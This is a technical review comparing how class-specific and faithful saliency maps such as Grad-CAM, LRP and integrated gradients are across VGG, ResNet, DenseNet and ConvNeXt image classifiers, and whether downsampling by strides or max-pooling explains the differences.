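Williamson and colleagues compared ResNet-50, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-Large and DenseNet-201, using public ImageNet weights. DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer takes as input the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept the ones it classified correctly. They then measured how much the strongest 5% of pixels overlapped between the saliency maps for the two most likely classes.

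All six methods compute a coarse map as a weighted sum of one layer's feature maps, but they choose the weights differently. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM derive them from gradients. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and records the change in the class's score. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and records the resulting score. CASE, the group's own method, works like Grad-CAM but first removes the part of the gradient that the class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with it.

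The table gives p-values, where a value below 0.05 is a pass and a value of 1 means the overlap was clearly above 50%. DenseNet appears twice because Williamson and colleagues read its maps at two layers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
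| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet, and only at its last convolution. The other three networks have no clear order. ResNet passes with Score-CAM and fails with Grad-CAM++, while VGG does the reverse. ConvNeXt passes with more methods than ResNet, although both shrink the image mainly with strided convolutions. The p-values are also a poor measure of the size of a difference, because with hundreds of images a median overlap slightly below 50% can be highly significant.

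The study can't show how stride affects the backward signal. In ResNet, ConvNeXt and DenseNet, the read-out layer lies above all the downsampling layers, so the gradient doesn't pass through them. In VGG-19, the gradient passes through one max-pooling layer. Strides and pooling can still influence these maps, but only through the features they help produce and the coarseness of the grid.

CASE passes everywhere, but its construction makes that likely in any network. Suppose A and B are the two most likely classes and each is the other's only contrast class. CASE then subtracts from each class's gradient the component along the other's. If the cosine between the original gradients was c, the cosine between the remainders is exactly −c. Two classes with nearly the same gradient, say c = 0.9, end up with nearly opposite ones, and after the final ReLU their maps hardly overlap. The effect is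 weaker with three contrast classes, though Williamson and colleagues found that using one, three, five or ten made little difference. CASE's passes therefore show that the two gradients are not identical, but not that each map marks the right evidence.

The subtraction would leave nothing if the two gradients were exactly parallel. The group checked 4,774 CASE maps from the four networks, and the remainder was always at least a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. Some class difference is therefore present at the top of all four networks, however similar their Grad-CAM maps look.

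### DenseNet read at two layers

Williamson and colleagues at first took DenseNet's passes as a sign that its features are more class-discriminative than those of the other networks. They then trained DenseNet-201 five times with different random seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32 pixel photographs in 100 classes. All methods passed again, and their ranking stayed the same, which makes chance in training an unlikely explanation for the DenseNet result. But they did not retrain the other three architectures this way, so the check can't show that DenseNet differs from them.

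They also computed the maps at a second read-out layer, the last normalisation layer, which comes directly after the last dense block. There, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed, and the four other methods that had passed at the first layer clearly failed. The change of read-out layer caused these failures, since the weights, the classifier head, the training and all the downsampling layers were the same in both tests.

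They attribute this result to sparse channel activation. They count a channel as active if its average over all positions exceeds 0.001. At DenseNet's last convolution, fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks and about 1,050 at DenseNet's normalisation layer. They infer that DenseNet uses a small, selective set of features for each class, and that this makes its saliency maps differ between classes.

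The number of active channels has to be compared with the total in each layer. In the standard DenseNet-201, every layer of a dense block adds 32 channels to a growing stack, and the last normalisation layer takes the whole stack of 1,920 as input. The last convolution therefore has only 32 output channels and could never have several hundred active ones. Twenty active channels out of 32 is 63%, and 1,050 out of 1,920 is 55%, so the last convolution isn't sparse unless the true average is far below 20.

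About half of the channels could also count as active by chance. The last convolution's output has not gone through a ReLU, so its values can be negative. If the channel averages were positive or negative at random, about 16 of the 32 would exceed the threshold even if no channel were selective.

A more likely explanation is that the two layers carry different amounts of the evidence. The head takes 1,920 channels as input, and 1,888 of them bypass the last convolution. A Grad-CAM map computed at that convolution covers only the 32 channels it adds, under 2% of the head's input. A map computed at the normalisation layer covers the full input, as does one computed at the last feature maps of ResNet-50. When Grad-CAM is computed at layers that cover the head's full input, it passes on none of the four networks.

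The small portion could still be informative. The last layer might add the details that separate two similar dog breeds, after earlier layers have detected a dog. Or the maps might differ only because 32 channels happen to have different weights for the two classes, without highlighting anything useful. Overlap scores can't distinguish these cases, but a grid test at both layers could.

The faithfulness results don't suggest that DenseNet's maps are unusually good. When Williamson and colleagues covered the strongest 5% of pixels in the Grad-CAM map, the class's probability fell by an average of 0.11 in DenseNet, 0.13 in VGG, 0.14 in ResNet and 0.19 in ConvNeXt. These drops also depend on how confident each network is, so the ranking is only weak evidence about the quality of the maps.

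### Total stride and the 5% threshold

The coarse grid limits the overlap test. With a total stride of 32, a 224×224 image gives a 7×7 grid of 49 cells, and 5% of that is about two and a half cells. The test then mostly measures whether both classes have the same strongest cell.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Bilinear enlargement puts the strongest point of a map at the centre of a cell, so the peak can only move in steps of a whole cell. Suppose that the strongest 5% of pixels form a disc around the peak. The disc has a radius of 28 pixels, and the overlap after the peak moves by one cell is:

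| Grid | Width of a cell | Share of cells in the top 5% | Overlap after a move of one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 32 pixels | 2.5 of 49 | 32% |
| 14×14 | 16 pixels | 9.8 of 196 | 64% |

A one-cell shift is enough to get below the 50% threshold on a 7×7 grid, but not on the 14×14 grid of VGG's last convolutional layer. Two networks whose maps both shift by one cell in response to the class could therefore get opposite results. Real maps aren't perfect discs, and a second peak elsewhere changes the numbers, but a larger total stride clearly makes the test easier to pass for small shifts.

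Grad-CAM fails on ResNet-50 even though the coarse grid makes the test easier to pass. This implies that the strongest cell is usually the same for the two most likely classes. These classes often share most of their visual features, so the shared cell may correctly reflect what the network uses.

In the CIFAR-100 check, an unmodified DenseNet-201 would reduce each 32×32 image to a single grid cell, so Williamson and colleagues presumably enlarged the images or changed the first layers. They don't say which, and the choice determines how many cells the top 5% contains.

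### Convergence in a small network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50

*When Explanations Lie* compares three networks of very different depths. The smallest, trained on CIFAR-10, has four convolutional, two max-pooling and two fully connected layers. The others are VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

In the structural similarity test described earlier, the propagation rules fell into the same two groups in ResNet-50 as in VGG-16. For a picture of both animals, LRP with positive contributions only gave VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that looked identical. With the maps scaled to values between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.0004.

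The paper's convergence test compares the backward signals from two random vectors instead of two classes, using 200 images with five random starts each. Plain LRP, which is the same as input×gradient in simple ReLU networks, did not converge, and neither did DeepLift. All other modified rules tested reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median for LRP with positive contributions only was above 0.999999.

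So these rules can produce maps that aren't class-specific even when the network is shallow or, like the CIFAR-10 network and VGG-16, has no strided convolutions. For such methods, the architecture has little effect on class specificity.

In convolutional layers, the paper computes the cosine across channels, separately at each position. The measure therefore detects local convergence but can miss differences that remain between regions.

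Two results do differ between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A version of LRP that gives positive contributions a weight of 5 and negative ones a weight of 4 converged less in VGG-16 but still converged considerably in ResNet-50. The mixed version, which keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers, preserved some differences between regions in VGG-16. According to the paper, it did not solve global convergence in ResNet-50, where global average pooling sends the same gradient vector to every position.

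If strides preserved class information better than max-pooling, ResNet-50 should have done better here. But ResNet-50 also has about three times as many layers and a head without position-specific weights, so the result doesn't show that max-pooling is better.

A saliency map also discards much of the information in the backward pass. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and LRP as distributions over routes through the network and compares the routes directly. Replacing trained weights with random ones layer by layer clearly changed the routes, even where the maps stayed similar. The experiment did not compare classes, but two classes with the same map may also have different routes.

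### Grid tests from the pixels to the last layer

Rao and colleagues applied the grid test at three depths in VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2×2 tiles and 2,000 maps per method. At the input pixels, all backpropagation methods did poorly in both networks, with positive values almost as common outside the target tile as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, input×gradient and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM.

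Most of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over input×gradient and integrated gradients therefore comes from the layer where people usually compute it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, repeated the test with VGG19 and ResNet152, then measured the scores at every depth of seven networks. VGG11, VGG19 and GoogLeNet downsample mostly by max-pooling, while ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt and Wide ResNet mostly use strided convolutions. In all seven, input×gradient and integrated gradients improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer, while Grad-CAM performed poorly except near the last layer.

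Low scores at the input pixels could mean that the class information is gone or that noise hides it. To find out which, Rao and colleagues blurred the maps with Gaussian filters up to 257 pixels wide, on images of 448×448 pixels. In VGG11, the blurred integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though computing them requires backpropagating through the entire network.

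This is among the best evidence about pooling in these studies. VGG11 has five max-pooling layers, and integrated gradients are an average of plain gradients multiplied by the change in the pixels. A wide blur can recover the correct tile only if the signal still favours that tile after passing through all five layers. So max-pooling adds noise without erasing the difference between regions. Blurring helped integrated gradients similarly in ResNet18, so the difference survives strided convolutions too.

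The blurred maps also tended to score well on the same images as Grad-CAM. Blurring raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80 in VGG11 and from 0.30 to 0.78 in VGG19.

### A suspicion about batch normalisation

Blurring worked less well for input×gradient, raising the scores in VGG but not in ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that this difference came from batch normalisation, which ResNet has and the standard VGG lacks, rather than from strided convolutions. They tested this by adding batch normalisation to VGG11, and later to VGG19.

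| Network | Downsampling | Batch normalisation | Does blurring help input×gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 and VGG19 | Max-pooling | No | Yes |
| VGG11 and VGG19, modified | Max-pooling | Yes | Not systematically |
| ResNet18 | Mostly strided convolutions | Yes | Not systematically |

The modified VGG networks behaved like ResNet18 even though they still used max-pooling. This is the most useful comparison in the study because, without the second row, the table would seem to show an effect of stride.

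Rao and colleagues attribute the effect to the signs of the contributions. Batch normalisation centres each channel's values on zero, which makes their signs largely arbitrary. Whether a feature counts for or against the class then depends on the bias terms that the layer adds afterwards, and a map cannot show those terms.

For example, suppose a region raises the "dog" logit by 4, with −5 from gradient times pixel values and +9 from bias terms. Input×gradient gives the region −5, and the grid test ignores negative values, so the region counts as having no evidence. In a network without bias terms, the pixel contributions would add up to the logit, and a wide blur would give roughly the right total for each tile.

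Integrated gradients should suffer less from this problem, since their values add up to the difference between the logits for the image and for a blank one, and that sum includes the effects of the bias terms. This would explain why blurring in ResNet18 helped integrated gradients but not input×gradient, although the experiments don't test this explanation.

The modified VGG also has different weights, because a network with batch normalisation has to be trained separately. The comparison is still much better controlled than one between VGG and ResNet, since the depth, head and downsampling layers stay the same.

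### High grid scores for LRP

Rao and colleagues also tested a version of LRP that keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers and uses only positive ones in nearly all the convolutional layers. It scored well at every depth, including the input pixels. This appears to contradict the finding in *When Explanations Lie* that nearly the same mixture loses class specificity in ResNet-50.

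Image size may account for part of the disagreement. For a 448×448 image, ResNet's final feature map has 14×14 cells, so each tile covers 7×7 cells. ResNet152, like ResNet-50, has three 3×3 convolutions in its last stage, and each can move the signal by at most one cell, so most of the signal that starts inside a tile should stay there. For an ordinary 224×224 photograph, the map has only 7×7 cells, and the same movement spans a much larger part of the image. The convergence can therefore do less damage in the grid test.

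Rao and colleagues found that scores changed a lot depending on how much extra weight the rule gave to positive contributions. Batch normalisation also complicates LRP, because one can merge it with the neighbouring layer or treat it separately. Both versions compute the same predictions but can distribute relevance differently. This may be one reason why Gairola and colleagues got an LRP score of only 9% on a ResNet-50 with a softmax head.

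### The pointing game on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Rebuffi and colleagues computed their correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes only on VGG-16. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every read-out layer, including those near the head. Information about the class must therefore be lost before the backpropagated signal reaches most of the max-pooling layers. Grad-CAM and input×gradient had negative correlations, like the signed plain gradient.

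The comparison of architectures used the pointing game on PASCAL VOC with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The most relevant results are for a difficult subset of images, in which objects of the chosen class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. Each score in the table comes from the method's best layer in that network.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Difference in percentage points |
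|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.0% | 82.3% | 8.3 |
| Input×gradient, at a hidden layer | 74.5% | 81.9% | 7.4 |
| Plain gradient, largest absolute value | 66.4% | 70.3% | 3.9 |
| Plain gradient, signed sum | 57.9% | 62.9% | 5.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 53.0% | 67.9% | 14.9 |
| Always pointing at the centre | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |

ResNet-50 scores higher than VGG-16 with every method, but its maps may not be more class-specific, because a method can also gain in this test by marking objects more precisely, whatever their class. The largest gap is for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change with the class in VGG-16. Guided backpropagation also did best at the pixels in VGG-16 but at a hidden layer in ResNet-50, so its result compares two read-out layers as much as two networks.

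The third row comes closest to a direct comparison of strides and pooling. In both networks, the plain gradient did best at a layer with a total stride of 8. To reach that layer, the gradient passes through two max-pooling layers in VGG-16 and two strided steps in ResNet-50. ResNet-50 scored only 3.9 points higher, so a large effect of stride on region-level differences is unlikely unless another feature of ResNet-50 cancels it. On the full set of images, where pointing at the centre already scores 69.6%, the plain gradient scored higher on VGG-16 (86.6%) than on ResNet-50 (83.9%).

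Rebuffi and colleagues also examined why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers. In ResNet-50, it did worse than pointing at the centre at most layers below the last one. They trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer and found that accuracy generally rose with depth in both networks, so earlier features contain less information about the class. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, an early feature map that responds to the fur of both a dog and a cat will mark both animals, whatever the weights. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each position can still distinguish the two animals.

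### Depth, width and bias terms

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, changed single design features of ResNet and measured the effect on faithfulness. They divided each image into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time and recorded how far the true class's logit fell. Their faithfulness score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total value of the map in each patch. A network might react to a blank patch because it has never seen one, so they first fine-tuned every network on images, half of which had a missing patch.

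| Change | Effect on the faithfulness score | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 | Lower with increasing depth | 70.6% → 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 to a wider version | Lower for almost all methods | 76.9% → 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | Higher for all methods | 76.9% → 75.1% |
| The same, also without bias terms | Higher still for almost all methods | 75.1% → 73.3% |

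They repeated the tests of depth, normalisation and bias terms on VGG networks and got the same results. They also found that maps of logits were more faithful than maps of probabilities for almost every method, in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have the same downsampling layers and differ only in the number of blocks between them, but their maps differ in quality. Depth alone could therefore explain a difference in map quality between VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

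Hesse and colleagues' results for normalisation fit those of Rao and colleagues, who found that blurring no longer helped after they added normalisation to VGG. When Hesse and colleagues removed only the normalisation layers from ResNet-50, every method they tested gave more faithful maps. Both groups suspect the bias terms, but Hesse and colleagues can't say whether the improvement comes from the biases inside those layers or from the normalisation itself.

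A different design can produce much larger differences. The best general method scored 0.26 on ResNet-50, while the built-in explanation of BagNet-33 scored 0.80. BagNet-33 is a ResNet variant that classifies small patches separately and averages their scores, which makes each patch's contribution easy to determine. Its accuracy was 68.4%, about 8 points lower than ResNet-50's.

None of this measures class specificity, because the score uses only the true class. But the protocol would also work with a second class. One could blank out the same patches, record the fall in both classes' logits, and check whether each class's map predicts the fall in its own logit better than the fall in the other.

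### Why these comparisons can't isolate stride

The standard versions of the four networks differ in nearly everything that could affect a map:

| Property | VGG-16 and VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling steps | 5 max-pooling | 4 strided, 1 max-pooling | 1 strided, 1 max-pooling, 3 average-pooling | 4 strided |
| Normalisation | None | Batch | Batch | Layer |
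| Shortcuts | None | Addition | Stacking of channels | Addition |
| Head | 3 fully connected layers | Average pooling, 1 linear layer | Average pooling, 1 linear layer | Average pooling, 1 linear layer |
| Grid at the last convolution | 14×14 | 7×7 | 7×7 | 7×7 |

Depth and training differ too, and ConvNeXt uses a much newer training recipe than VGG. Even if the effects of these properties were additive, four networks would be too few to separate six or seven of them. Adding more ResNets doesn't help, since they all share the same strides, normalisation and kind of head.

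Studies disagree on whether VGG or ResNet produces better saliency maps, which suggests that neither family is generally better.

| Study | What it measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson and colleagues | Top-5% overlap, Grad-CAM | Neither, both fail |
| *When Explanations Lie* | Convergence of mixed LRP | VGG-16 |
| Rao and colleagues | Grid test, blurred input×gradient | VGG, unless it has batch normalisation |
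| Rebuffi and colleagues | Pointing game, difficult images | ResNet-50 |
| Hesse and colleagues | Faithfulness | VGG-16 |

The split partly reflects the different properties being measured. ResNet-50's maps can be better at pointing to the right object while VGG-16's maps more accurately predict the effect of removing patches. No row of the table shows an advantage that only the difference between strides and pooling could explain.

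The studies agree much more about the read-out layer and the propagation rule. Rao and colleagues found the same rise towards the last layer in networks with either kind of downsampling, and the result for DenseNet reversed between two of its layers. The pointing game gives a sense of how much the rule matters. On the difficult images, the choice of method changes the score by 21.5 points within VGG-16 and 19.4 within ResNet-50, whereas switching networks under the same method changes it by 3.9 to 14.9 points.

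DenseNet's results are compatible with the trend towards better localisation at later layers. Its maps overlapped less at the earlier of the two layers, but two maps can have little overlap even when neither highlights the right object.

The two studies that changed only the normalisation also found that it matters. The saliency maps of a standard VGG and a ResNet could therefore differ in class specificity even if strides and max-pooling had the same effect on it.
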